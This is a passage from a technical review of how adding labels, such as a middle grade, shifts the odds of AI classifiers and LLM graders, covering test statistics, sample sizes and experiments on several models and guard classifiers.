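Half the sum of these squared differences therefore has exactly the expectation that we need to subtract:

y = d² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2, so E[y] = Δ²

Suppose the measured shift is 0.25 nats and the repeats differ by 0.12 nats on the short list and 0.16 on the long one. Then y is 0.0625 − 0.02, or 0.0425, and its square root is 0.21 nats. A single item's y is unreliable and can be negative, so the researchers average y over items before taking the square root. This root-mean-square shift gives extra weight to large shifts and doesn't show their direction. They also report the average signed shift.

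The derivation doesn't require the two lists to be equally noisy, which is an advantage over subtracting the average size of the repeat differences from the average size of the shifts. When the researchers tried both methods on artificial data without a menu effect, the squared excess averaged zero, but the simpler method gave a positive result. For example, if normally distributed errors have standard deviations of 0.1 nats on the short list and 0.3 on the long one, noise alone produces an average absolute shift of 0.25 nats, but the average absolute repeat difference across the two lists is only 0.23.

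The errors have to be independent. If a service stores its answers and returns the same one to a repeated request, the repeats will show no noise, and the statistic will count all the noise as a menu effect. Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a trivial change of wording might still shift its odds. A tester could reword the instructions slightly without changing the labels, and compare the resulting shifts with those from the new label.

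### Probabilities of zero

Log-odds are undefined when a probability is zero. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, and a third of those in a pilot study were exactly zero. Rajput and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε of 0.005 to both probabilities:

L = ln((P(A) + ε) / (P(B) + ε))

L depends heavily on rounding and on the constant when a probability is near zero. A change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 1.00 and 0.00 shifts L by 1.1 nats, while a change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49 shifts it by only 0.04. This is another good reason to concentrate on contested items.

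The constant can also create a small false shift when the new label takes a lot of probability, as a middle label often will. If the probabilities of "pass" and "fail" drop from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.15 and 0.05, their ratio is still 3 to 1, but L falls by 0.05 nats. The researchers repeated their analysis with a constant of 0.01 and reached the same conclusions. In most of their tests, though, the added label took very little probability, so a study of middle labels would need to repeat this check.

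### Showing that nothing moved

A small or noisy study can miss a large shift, so failing to find one does not show that there is none. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the shift is large enough to matter and requires evidence that it isn't. The tester first decides which shifts are too small to matter, for instance those between −0.10 and 0.10 nats, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

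Rajput and colleagues used limits of ±0.10 nats for one of their log-odds comparisons. With those limits, an average shift of 0.03 nats with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08 would pass an equivalence test, because the whole interval lies within them. If the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.12, the same average would show neither a shift nor its absence, because the interval includes zero but extends past 0.10.

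When the researchers tested whether separate questions in the same call affect one another, they required the average change in probability to be within ±0.02. Opposite shifts can cancel in that average, so they also required the root-mean-square change per item to be below 0.01.

Confidence intervals should also reflect the number of items, not the number of calls, because a thousand calls about ten texts give little evidence about an eleventh. Rajput and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both use a bootstrap over items. They repeatedly draw items at random from the original set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the result each time to see how much it varies.

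### An index from zero to one

Buchanan and Foster turn the log-odds shift into a score between zero and one. If D is the difference between the log-odds of two options on the short list and on the long one, their IIA index is:

I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|)

The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the shift grows. If two options started at even odds, the score would be twice the smaller share after the shift. For example, a shift of 0.3 nats would change the shares to about 57 and 43 percent, for a score of 0.85. The 0.88-nat shift in the survey example from *Measuring the Machine* would give a score of 0.59.

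Researchers can calculate D directly for an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download. Such a model gives every possible next word or symbol a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between two labels' logits is their log-odds. If the logits are 2.1 and 1.3 with the short list and 1.9 and 1.4 with the long one, the log-odds fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so D is 0.3. One run per prompt is enough because nothing is sampled.

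Commercial models often return only their choice, so Buchanan and Foster asked OpenAI and Anthropic models each three-option question 50 times and estimated the probabilities from the answers. Sampling adds noise. Because the index ignores the sign of D, this noise can only lower the score of a model that obeys IIA. Suppose such a model prefers one option by 70 to 30 and never picks the third. With 50 answers per list, and without the swapped copies that reduce the noise, its average score would be about 0.83 instead of 1. Scores from logits are therefore not directly comparable with scores from sampled answers.

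The index also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Halving the temperature doubles every gap in log-odds, so a shift of 0.3 nats becomes 0.6 and the score drops from 0.85 to 0.71. Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1 for all their models. Even so, a model whose logits are all twice as far apart as another's will score lower, even though both rank the options the same way.

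The third portfolio in their tests had a lower expected return and a higher risk than both of the others, so it was irrelevant by design. A middle label is not irrelevant in this way, so adding one may bring even a coherent grader's score below 1.

### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers needed to detect a shift follows from its standard error. If a grader chooses between two labels n times and picks one of them with probability p, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about 1 / (n·p(1 − p)). The shift compares two such estimates, so its variance is about twice as large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of size D at the usual 5 percent level, the required number of answers per list is:

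n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 / (p(1 − p) × D²)

With p = 0.7 and D = 0.2 nats, this comes to about 1,900 answers per list for a single item. Only answers that use one of the two old labels count, so if "partial" takes 30 percent of the answers, the long list needs about 2,700 in total. Seshadri and Ugander report that Luce made a similar rough calculation for lists of two and three options and also arrived at thousands of samples.

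Items near even odds need the fewest answers to test, as Buchanan and Foster also point out. Detecting the same shift takes about 1,600 answers per list at p = 0.5, but 4,400 at p = 0.9 and 8,300 at p = 0.95. Larger shifts need far fewer answers. For example, a shift of 0.5 nats at p = 0.7 needs only 300 per list.

Studies pool items because measuring the shift for each item separately takes so many answers. If 100 items all have p = 0.7 and shift by 0.2 nats in the same direction, about 19 answers per item and list are enough to detect the average shift. If the shifts differ, 19 answers are too few to tell which items shifted. Zero counts also become a problem again with so few answers per item. At p = 0.9, about one in seven batches of 19 answers will contain only one of the two labels.

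Models that return probabilities can be tested with far fewer calls. In Jev, the noise in one measured shift was about 0.16 nats, so around five repeats of the comparison would be enough to detect a shift of 0.2 nats on a single item. Each comparison takes four calls, because it uses two label orders on each of the two lists, so the total is about 20 calls.

Testing every possible list takes far more data than comparing two. Three labels can form four lists of two or more, but ten labels can form 1,013, and an odd probability on just one of them violates IIA. Seshadri and Ugander prove that to catch all such violations, a test needs a sample size that grows at least exponentially with the number of labels. For a test that covers only pairs of labels, the minimum they derive grows in proportion to the number of labels. These are lower limits, so a practical test may need more. An operator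 who wants to know how adding "partial" affects a pass/fail scale can avoid most of this sampling by comparing just two lists, but the result won't show what happens when another label is added.

### Testing without changing the list

Economists often have data in which everyone chose from the same list. The standard test for such data comes from Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. They fit a version of Luce's formula in which each option's strength depends on features such as its price. They then remove everyone who chose a certain option and fit the model again to the rest. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates, θ for the full data and θ′ for the reduced data, should be about the same. The test statistic weighs the difference between them by its uncertainty:

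T = (θ′ − θ)ᵀ [cov(θ′) − cov(θ)]⁻¹ (θ′ − θ)

In Hausman and McFadden's example, 1,408 households had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they removed the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of operating costs almost tripled. The test statistic T was 20.9, and a value above 16.8 would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the model were right. But they warn that the result may mean IIA failed, the model used the wrong features, or both. They also found that T is sometimes negative in real samples, although in theory it should not be.

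Paul Allison writes on the Statistical Horizons website that the test had long bothered him because removing Ross Perot's voters from data on the 1992 US presidential election doesn't show how people would have voted without Perot on the ballot. The remaining voters had also seen his name there. Allison now accepts that the comparison can reveal something about the model, but he still does not recommend the test. In *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, Cheng and Long (2007) ran simulations of the most common tests and concluded that those based on a reduced set of choices are "unsatisfactory for applied work".

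Dropping all the "partial" grades from a finished evaluation has the same weakness, because the grader had "partial" available when it chose the other grades. A grader is much easier to rerun than an election, so the evaluator can remove "partial" from the list of labels and have the grader grade everything again.

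## What happens to a classifier's odds when a label is added?

A direct-decision model returns probabilities, so researchers can measure how an added label shifts the odds between two others without estimating those odds from thousands of single answers. Rajput and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 299,463 calls to version 1.13 of Jev, for about seven dollars. They fixed their hypotheses, items, added labels and analysis code before the first measurement.

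### One more label in Jev

The items came from three public datasets. BANKING77 contains bank customers' messages labeled with 77 intents, CLINC150 contains requests labeled with 150 intents, and AG News contains news articles labeled with four topics. The researchers used 1,000 items from each of the first two and 500 from AG News, which served as a control.

The gold label is the one marked correct in the dataset. To find its strongest rival, the researchers gave Jev the full list of labels in two random orders and took the wrong label with the highest average probability. The short list contained only the gold label and this rival, and the long list added one more label. The researchers tried five kinds of added label for each item, and chose the similar ones by using a small language model to compare the labels' meanings.

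| Added label | Its share of the probability | Systematic shift in nats, BANKING77 / CLINC150 / AG News | Average shift towards the gold label, added label last / first | Items whose top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another field, e.g. a news topic for a bank message | 0.1% | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.17 | +0.05 / −0.01 | 5.6% |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.1% | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.24 | +0.03 / +0.05 | 5.8% |
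| Similar to the gold label | 1.0% | 0.31 / 0.26 / 0.24 | +0.01 / +0.10 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the rival | 1.3% | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.25 | +0.10 / +0.18 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 10.4% | 0.52 / 0.43 / 0.56 | +0.36 / +0.57 | 14.7% |

The shares and the changed top choices are for BANKING77, and the average shifts combine BANKING77 and CLINC150. The systematic shift is the root-mean-square shift on the 647 contested items after subtracting the noise. On the two main datasets, the noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. All ten results on these datasets are statistically significant, so Jev violates IIA with every kind of label added.

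The first two rows are the most surprising, because the added labels received almost no probability. Suppose the gold label has a probability of 0.70 and the rival has 0.30. If a new label takes 0.1 percentage points, all from the rival, the log-odds change by only 0.003 nats. A shift of 0.20 nats requires a much larger change in the probabilities, for example to 0.74 and 0.26. Nearly all of the rival's loss must then go to the gold label, so adding a label raises the probability of an old one, which violates regularity too. Rajput and colleagues left a direct test of regularity for later work, but their figures are hard to explain without such gains.

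When any of the first four labels was added, the top choice changed for 5 to 6 percent of all BANKING77 items, compared with 1 percent between identical calls, and for 14 to 16 percent of contested items. A label needs at least a third of the probability to lead a list of three, so one with an average share of 0.1 percent can be the top choice on very few items. Apart from ties, almost all the changes in the first two rows must therefore be reversals, which violate contraction consistency. With the paraphrase, the top choice changed for 15 percent of all items and 31 percent of contested ones, but some of these items may have moved to the paraphrase, which the rule allows.

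Accuracy hardly changed, from 85.5 percent with two labels to between 85.3 and 86.1 percent with three, because about as many items changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

The average shifts in the table are smaller than the systematic ones because the odds moved in different directions on different items. Adding a label similar to the rival moved the odds towards the gold label by 0.10 nats on average, which fits Tversky's similarity effect. An attraction effect would have moved them towards the rival. Adding a label similar to the gold label had no clear average effect when it came last. Labels from another field and random labels moved the odds slightly towards the gold label on average, but only on items where it was already ahead, so they may have slightly strengthened an existing preference.

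The similar labels and the paraphrase shifted the odds further towards the gold label when they came first on the list than when they came last. On 200 items, the researchers replaced the labels' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original text into a description. The systematic shift was as large as before or larger, so the wording of the names was not its main cause.

These results cover only one version of one model, tested on short label names without fuller definitions. No person reviewed the added labels. Anthropic's model Claude drafted the paraphrases and checked 300 of the similar labels, and it judged four of those to be plausible correct answers.

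### What a paraphrase of the wrong label does

Debreu's second recording of the Beethoven symphony and the red bus are near-copies of an existing option. For a classifier, a paraphrase of the rival label is the same kind of near-copy. Adding one tests two theories of choice against each other, because they predict opposite results.

Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase has its own strength, and adding it does not change the gold label's odds against the rival. If the paraphrase is as strong as the rival, the gold label's odds against the two wordings combined are half its odds against the rival alone, a log-odds shift of −ln 2, or −0.69 nats.

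In Tversky's elimination by aspects, choosers discard options one feature at a time. The rival and its paraphrase have the same features, so any feature that rules out one rules out both. The gold label is therefore chosen exactly as often as before, and the two wordings split the rival's old share evenly. The gold label's odds against the rival alone double (+0.69 nats), while its odds against the pair stay the same.

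Rajput and colleagues tested these predictions on 547 contested items from BANKING77 and CLINC150. They excluded paraphrases that were more similar to the gold label than to the rival, and always put the paraphrase last on the list.

| | Gold label | Rival | Paraphrase | Shift against the rival | Shift against both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, before | 0.66 | 0.34 | – | – | – |
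| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | +0.365 | −0.110 |

The result lies between the two theories. The gold label kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wordings' combined probability instead of half. The shift against the rival is 53 percent of what elimination by aspects predicts. The shift against both wordings is 84 percent of the way from Luce's prediction to the elimination-by-aspects prediction.

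Jev thus treats the paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original. Items varied a lot around the averages, and the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording on a quarter of them. Splitting a label's probability can also change which label wins. If a wrong label leads the correct one by 0.52 to 0.48 and a third of its probability goes to a paraphrase, the wrong label drops to 0.35 and the correct label wins. The experiment only duplicated wrong labels, which helped the correct label, but including two wordings of the correct label could make it lose in the same way.

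### Longer lists and separate questions

In another experiment, the researchers kept the gold label and the rival in the first two places and lengthened the list step by step to 255 labels. One version added unrelated labels from other fields, such as names of emotions. The other added labels from the same dataset first, then unrelated ones when those ran out.

| Labels on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
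|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic shift, unrelated labels | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Systematic shift, same dataset first | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average shift towards the gold label, unrelated labels | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, same dataset first | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

The shifts cover 283 contested items, and the accuracy figures cover all 1,000 items in the experiment. The squared shift, averaged over both versions, grew by 0.134 each time the list doubled, while the noise barely grew. Going from 2 to 255 labels takes about seven doublings, which add 0.94 to the squared shift, equivalent to a shift of 0.97 nats.

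A shift of 1 nat in the log-odds can move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86. Accuracy suffers much less because the shift is too small to change the answer for most items. The shift therefore mainly affects software that compares the probability with a fixed threshold. If an operator tunes the threshold on a list of 20 labels and later expands the list to 60, the threshold no longer selects the same kind of case.

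A single call to Jev can contain several questions, each with its own options. Rajput and colleagues asked the two-label question alone and then together with up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions, or with a question about one of the two labels. The average probability of the gold label changed by less than 0.0006 in all nine conditions, and the root-mean-square change per item was below 0.003. Both figures are far inside the equivalence limits the researchers had set. Options thus affect one another only within the same question.

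Two local models show how much the size of the effect depends on the system. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores into shares. Adding one label shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Adding the paraphrase lowered the gold label's log-odds against both wordings combined by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.69 that Luce's rule predicts for equally strong wordings. The rule predicts a drop of 0.56 if the paraphrase is about three-quarters as strong as the original.

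The other system was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model. The researchers put all the options in its prompt and read off the probability of each label's name. Adding one label shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than in Jev. The large shift may not carry over to stronger language models, because with two labels Qwen was right on only 55 percent of the contested items, compared with 73 percent for Jev and 75 percent for Kev-4B.

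Stable odds did not guarantee better answers. With 255 labels, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B's accuracy on contested items dropped to 58 percent and Jev's to 63 percent. Both comparisons were exploratory.

### An accuracy law for Laya

Khan and colleagues at Intel repeated the test in November 2026 on the released version of Laya and on a version they had trained further, partly on support tickets. Another language model wrote and labelled the test items, which were short messages such as support tickets and requests to human resources.

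For each item, they shuffled the wrong labels once, then listed the gold label with the first wrong label, with the first two, and so on. The longest lists had 12 labels for two of the label sets, 24 for a combined set and 35 for a set mixed from five tasks.

These lists first allowed them to study how accuracy falls as labels are added. Suppose all wrong labels are equally strong and the scorer obeys IIA. If the odds of the gold label against any one of them are r, its odds against all K − 1 of them together are r / (K − 1). When accuracy tracks the gold label's probability, the logarithm of correct over incorrect answers then falls by exactly one unit for each unit of log(K − 1). The researchers allowed this slope, c, to vary:

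log(correct / incorrect) = a − c · log(K − 1)

The slopes were between 0.68 and 0.88 in all eight combinations of model and label set. For example, the released model got about 95 percent of the support tickets right when choosing between two labels. With its slope of 0.84, the formula gives an accuracy of 73 percent for 12 labels, compared with the measured 74 percent. A slope of 1 would give 64 percent.

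A slope below 1 does not by itself show that IIA fails, because real wrong labels differ in strength and most of the added ones are so implausible that they hardly compete. The law is therefore more useful for predicting accuracy than for testing IIA. When the researchers fitted it to lists of up to six labels, it predicted accuracy to within 0.6 points on average for 7 to 12 labels and 1.2 points for 16 to 24. It also worked on the human resources messages when they took the slope from the support tickets and measured only two-label accuracy on the messages. But it failed on the mixed set, where it predicted 69 percent accuracy for the further-trained model with 35 labels and actual accuracy was 54 percent.

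### How Laya's odds moved

To test IIA, Khan and colleagues measured the odds between the gold label and the first wrong label on each list. Each doubling of the list's length raised the log-odds in favor of the gold label by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in the further-trained one. None of the confidence intervals included zero, so both versions violate IIA.

These figures are not comparable with Jev's because they are for raw scores, which Laya's software divides by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. The temperature is always 5.0 in the further-trained model, so the log-odds a user would see grow by 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

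In the released model, the software adds to the effect because it divides the raw scores by a temperature that depends on the number of labels. The temperature is 1.91 for two labels and 1.00 for six to ten. On the human resources messages, the average lead in raw scores rose from 3.6 with two labels to 4.3 with ten, but after the division it rose from 1.9 to 4.3 nats. Even if the raw lead had stayed at 3.6, the change of temperature alone would have raised the visible log-odds by 1.7 nats, so an engineer who inspected only the raw scores would have missed most of the shift.

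The researchers also asked the models to choose between the gold label and each wrong label, one pair at a time. They predicted that the gold label would win on the full list if it won every pair. For the longest lists in the three sets of up to 24 labels, this method predicted accuracy reasonably well, to within 4.7 points. For example, the further-trained model got 79.7 percent of items right with 24 labels, and the prediction from the pairs was 75.0 percent. But the pairs predicted the gold label's probability poorly, with an average error of 9 to 23 points.

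Although accuracy matched between the pairs and the full list, in 6 to 22 percent of cases the gold label won either every pair or the full list, but not both. Each of these cases breaks contraction consistency, which requires the label that wins on the full list to win every pair it appears in. If the gold label won every pair but not the full list, the label that won the full list had lost its pair with the gold label. If the gold label won the full list, it had lost at least one pair.

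However, label order probably explains some of these disagreements, so not all of them can be counted as menu effects. When the researchers changed only the order of the labels in the longest lists, the released model changed its answer on 8 to 19 percent of items and the further-trained one on 2 to 11 percent.

### Why did extra labels help in Laya and hurt in Jev?

Longer lists moved the odds towards the gold label in Laya, but long lists of unrelated labels moved them towards the rival in Jev. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain these opposite results.

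The length of the lists is one of them. The test of Laya's odds stopped at 8 to 12 labels. Jev's average shift with unrelated labels was slightly positive at 4 and 8 labels, −0.04 nats at 16, and clearly negative from 32 onwards, where there are no figures for Laya's odds.

The studies also compared the gold label with different rivals. Rajput and colleagues used the strongest wrong label and measured shifts only on contested items, where the gold label started with an average probability of about 0.66. Khan and colleagues used a random wrong label, which the gold label usually beat easily. In the further-trained model, the gold label's average lead with two labels was 3.3 to 5.2 nats after the division, and even the lower figure corresponds to a probability of 0.97. If extra labels tend to strengthen whatever preference a model already has, they would help the gold label on almost every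 item in Laya but on fewer in Jev.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gold label was ahead on average in Jev too. Long lists of unrelated labels may instead move Jev's odds closer to even, which would also lower the odds of whichever label is ahead. Neither group tested this.

The added labels also differed. Laya's came from the same sets as the gold label and the rival, so some probably resembled the rival and took probability from it, as similar labels did in Jev. Khan and colleagues mention this possibility but did not control how similar the labels were. The closest comparison would be Jev's lists with labels from the same dataset, but Rajput and colleagues report the direction of the shift only for the unrelated labels.

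### Tests with a label in the middle

Neither study added a label whose meaning lies between the gold label and its rival. Most of their labels were topics or intents, which have no order. A middle label such as "partial" resembles both of its neighbours and often receives a large share of the probability, while the similar labels in Jev received about 1 percent. The sizes of these shifts therefore cannot be applied to a pass/fail scale, but the shifts do make it unlikely that the odds would stay fixed.

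A direct test would give a classifier the same items with and without the middle label. Entailment is an obvious task for this, because the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and many datasets also include a "neutral" label for cases where neither is true. *AutoPrompt* (2020) reports results for the language models BERT and RoBERTa with and without "neutral". But the two-label and three-label results come from different versions of the test set, so they don't show how adding the label would change a model's output for any one pair of sentences.

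A similar comparison in sentiment analysis is easy to misread. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, tested language models on Turkish product reviews labelled negative, neutral or positive. When they excluded the neutral reviews, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B rose from 77.3 to 90.8 percent.

The higher score came from leaving out the neutral reviews, not from shortening the list of labels. With three labels, Qwen3 labelled 985 of 1,274 reviews correctly, including about 90 of the 288 neutral ones. Leaving out the neutral reviews gives about 895 correct answers out of 986, or 90.8 percent, which matches the higher score. The same calculation works for the other models. The study does show that "neutral" was available but underused, since Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70 percent of the neutral reviews as positive.

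*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares sentiment judgments made on a continuous scale with forced choices between two labels. The share of positive judgments was 39.9 percent on the scale and 24.6 percent with two labels. This difference can't be attributed to the scale's room for middling answers, because a continuous scale also changes how the model responds. The result also depended on wording, because the bias reversed when "No" meant "positive".

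The closest test of an added middle option comes from research on social bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), models answered yes/no questions with and without the option "Skip". The models used the option, but adding it rarely shifted their preferences between the other answers by more than 5 percentage points.

This is some evidence that a middle option can leave the other choices largely intact. However, near even odds, a change of 5 points equals 0.20 nats, as large as the smallest systematic shifts on Jev's main datasets. The percentages are also averages over many items, so opposite changes can cancel, and leaving out the skipped questions can change the balance of the remaining answers. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), by contrast, adding "Cannot be determined" changed speech models' gender preferences in unexpected ways,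 although the models seldom gave neutral responses more than half the time.

An older experiment with ChatGPT shows that an extra label can have a very large effect even when it is rarely chosen. *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* (2024) had ChatGPT decide whether each of 181 citations served as background or as evidence. The study also offered a third label and tried several names for it.

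| Name of the third label | "Background" | "Evidence" | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 82 | 99 | 0 |
| "General" | 42 | 117 | 22 |
| "Pending" | 10 | 163 | 8 |

When "Pending" replaced "Other", the number of citations labelled "evidence" rose by 64. ChatGPT had never used "Other", so at least 64 citations must have reversed from "background" to "evidence". With either name, repeated runs disagreed on only about 15 of the 181 citations (8 percent), so noise is not a plausible explanation.

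The experiment replaced the third label with a different one and did not include a list with only two labels. "Pending" is also closer to "unsure" than to a midpoint between background and evidence, so the result is more relevant to labels that postpone a decision than to those that mark a middle grade.

None of these studies isolates what a middle label does to the odds between its neighbours on the same items.

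### Safety classifiers with a class between safe and unsafe

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, check users' requests to an AI system and its replies. Most choose between "safe" and "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which safety policy applies.

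The developers had few examples of controversial content, so they created the label from disagreements between models:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained a strict model that leaned towards "unsafe" and a loose one that leaned towards "safe", by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
3. They had both models label the other half and marked the texts on which the two disagreed as "controversial".
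4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

A larger model then corrected errors in the labels. The method closely resembles an ordered-threshold model, because the strict and loose models set their thresholds at different points on a scale of harmfulness, and "controversial" covers the texts between the two.

The Qwen Team also trained a version without the third label and compared the two models. Since the test datasets have only two labels, they scored the three-label model twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

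| Dataset of user prompts | Two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The better mode beats the two-label model on all three datasets, but which mode is better depends on how lenient the dataset's own labels are. In nine of the 14 comparisons, the two-label score lies between the strict and loose scores or equals one of them. We would expect roughly this if the old boundary lay between the two new ones, in which case a coherent grader would produce no reversals. This is weak evidence, though, because F1 can rise and then fall as a boundary moves.

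The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a label to the list of options, because the two versions are separate models trained on data with different labels. The Qwen Team also reports only overall scores, which don't show whether any text moved from "safe" to "unsafe" when "controversial" became available, or how the odds of "safe" versus "unsafe" changed.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses five ordered levels of safety for images and text. Its 8-billion-parameter guard model chose the exact level 71.5 percent of the time and was at most one level off 96.6 percent of the time. It mostly confused neighbouring levels, which suggests that it treats the labels as steps on one scale. If so, a new level would take probability mainly from its neighbours. But the model was only tested with the five-level list, so the results don't show which texts would get a different label with a shorter one.

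## What happens when a grader's scale gains a middle grade or more steps?

In the basic test, a grader marks the same answers with and without "partial" as an option. Several recent experiments on grading scales come close to this test. Some merge the middle grade into the others after grading, and some replace a short scale with a longer one.

### Pass/fail against pass/partial/fail

A middle grade should matter most for answers that graders find hard to place. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) gives an idea of how common such answers are when the task is to check facts. Sixty judges, which differed in model, prompt detail and reasoning effort, were given the verified answer to each question and marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and agreement fell below 90 percent on only 47 (8 percent).

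Judges can agree that a half-right answer is incorrect because they may all be strict in the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect. It rejected 10.8 percent of the answers even though people had accepted them, and accepted only 0.9 percent that people had rejected. Some of the answers it rejected agreed with the facts but were not specific enough. Adding a "partial" label would probably move such answers out of "incorrect" and leave "correct" almost unchanged. If all 10.8 percent moved, the ratio of correct to incorrect verdicts would rise from 1.6 to 2.3, even though no answer had switched between those two labels. This is only a prediction, since the judge never had a third label.

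*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) examines what a pass/fail grade hides, in effect using an ordered-threshold model with one cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0 and a judge starts to exaggerate, multiplying every score by 1.5. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.6 and a score of −0.4 becomes −0.6. No pass/fail verdict changes, because no score crosses 0. But if the scale has a middle grade, "partial", for scores from −0.5 to 0.5, the first answer moves from "partial" to "pass" and the second from "partial" to "fail".

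Cole constructed 14 such stretches from one judge's grades on mathematics and science problems. All were visible with three grades, but none in the pass/fail verdicts. He recommends at least three grades when the verdicts are used to train a model. Even then, if all scores rise together, the grades can't show whether the answers improved or the judge became more lenient. His model also fitted the mathematics and science data only approximately and failed on HealthBench, so it's risky to assume that every rubric has a single underlying scale.

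Merging grades afterwards avoids a second round of grading, but it doesn't show how a judge would have graded with fewer options. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges that grade AI agents' tool use as 0, 0.5 or 1. To get a binary scale, the researchers changed every 0.5 to whichever of 0 or 1 agreed with the benchmark's own programmatic check. The judges' ranking on this scale was almost uncorrelated with their original ranking (rank correlation 0.03).

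The researchers conclude that the middle verdict holds useful information and recommend keeping it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because their rule counts every 0.5 as correct, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect binary score. Nobody asked the judges to choose again without 0.5, so the comparison contains no reversals and can't show which verdict they would have chosen instead.

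A grader may also never choose the extra label. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev had the option "cannot assess" in 8,798 binary judgments and never chose it. The option may still have affected Jev's judgments, since Rajput and colleagues found that labels with almost no probability shifted its odds. Detecting such a shift here would require running the same judgments without the option.

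In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) asked four small Qwen2.5 models whether statements expressed a causal relationship. The models judged the same statements first by completing a sentence with "True" or "False" and then by giving a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. For "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which is a correlation, most of the models leaned towards "True". On the rating scales, however, the probabilities did not rise steadily towards the causal end for this statement, whereas they did for a plainly causal statement about rain and flooding.

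This is roughly what a middle grade should do for a doubtful case. But the question changed along with the scale. The true/false answer was about whether the statement was causal, while the rating of 3 out of 5 was about how strong its causal content was, so the example can't show what the extra steps did by themselves.

### How many grades does a model use?

A grader may not use every step on its scale. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, tested this in nine direct-decision models: Jev 1.13, three sizes of Kev and five sizes of another open family, StartLux. They used 40 datasets of 5,000 items each. The labels formed an ordered scale, such as star ratings or toxicity levels, in 36 datasets and were unordered categories in the other four.

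To count the grades in use, the researchers start from the entropy of the label shares, which is larger when the labels are used more evenly:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of items that receive label j.

The effective number of labels is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the label distribution. If a grader uses five grades equally often, H is ln 5 and the effective number is 5. If it gives 60 percent of the answers a 4, 30 percent a 5 and 10 percent a 3, H is 0.90 and the effective number is about 2.5. When the correct grades are spread evenly over all five levels, this grader's effective number is 49 percent of theirs.

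On the ordered scales, the models' decisions covered on average 60 to 76 percent of the effective range of the correct grades, depending on the model. On the unordered tasks, they covered 87 to 102 percent. A figure above 100 means that the predictions were spread more evenly than the correct labels. In an extreme case, on a 14-level toxicity scale with balanced correct levels, Jev put 66.2 percent of the texts in the lowest level, so its effective range was about 3.5 levels.

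The models' most common grades were often outside the middle of the scale. Jev's was in the lower third on 21 datasets, in the middle third on nine and in the upper third on six. StartLux-4B's was in the middle third more often, on 19 datasets. Bigger models didn't reliably use more of the scale. On the ordered tasks, Kev-4B was more accurate than Kev-0.8B but used slightly less of the range.

These figures describe the whole batch rather than single answers, so a grader that picked grades at random would have a nearly perfect effective range. A grader that used too few grades might still respect IIA. Still, the figures give an operator reason not to assume that a new step will get its fair share of the answers.

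### The same texts on 2 to 14 levels

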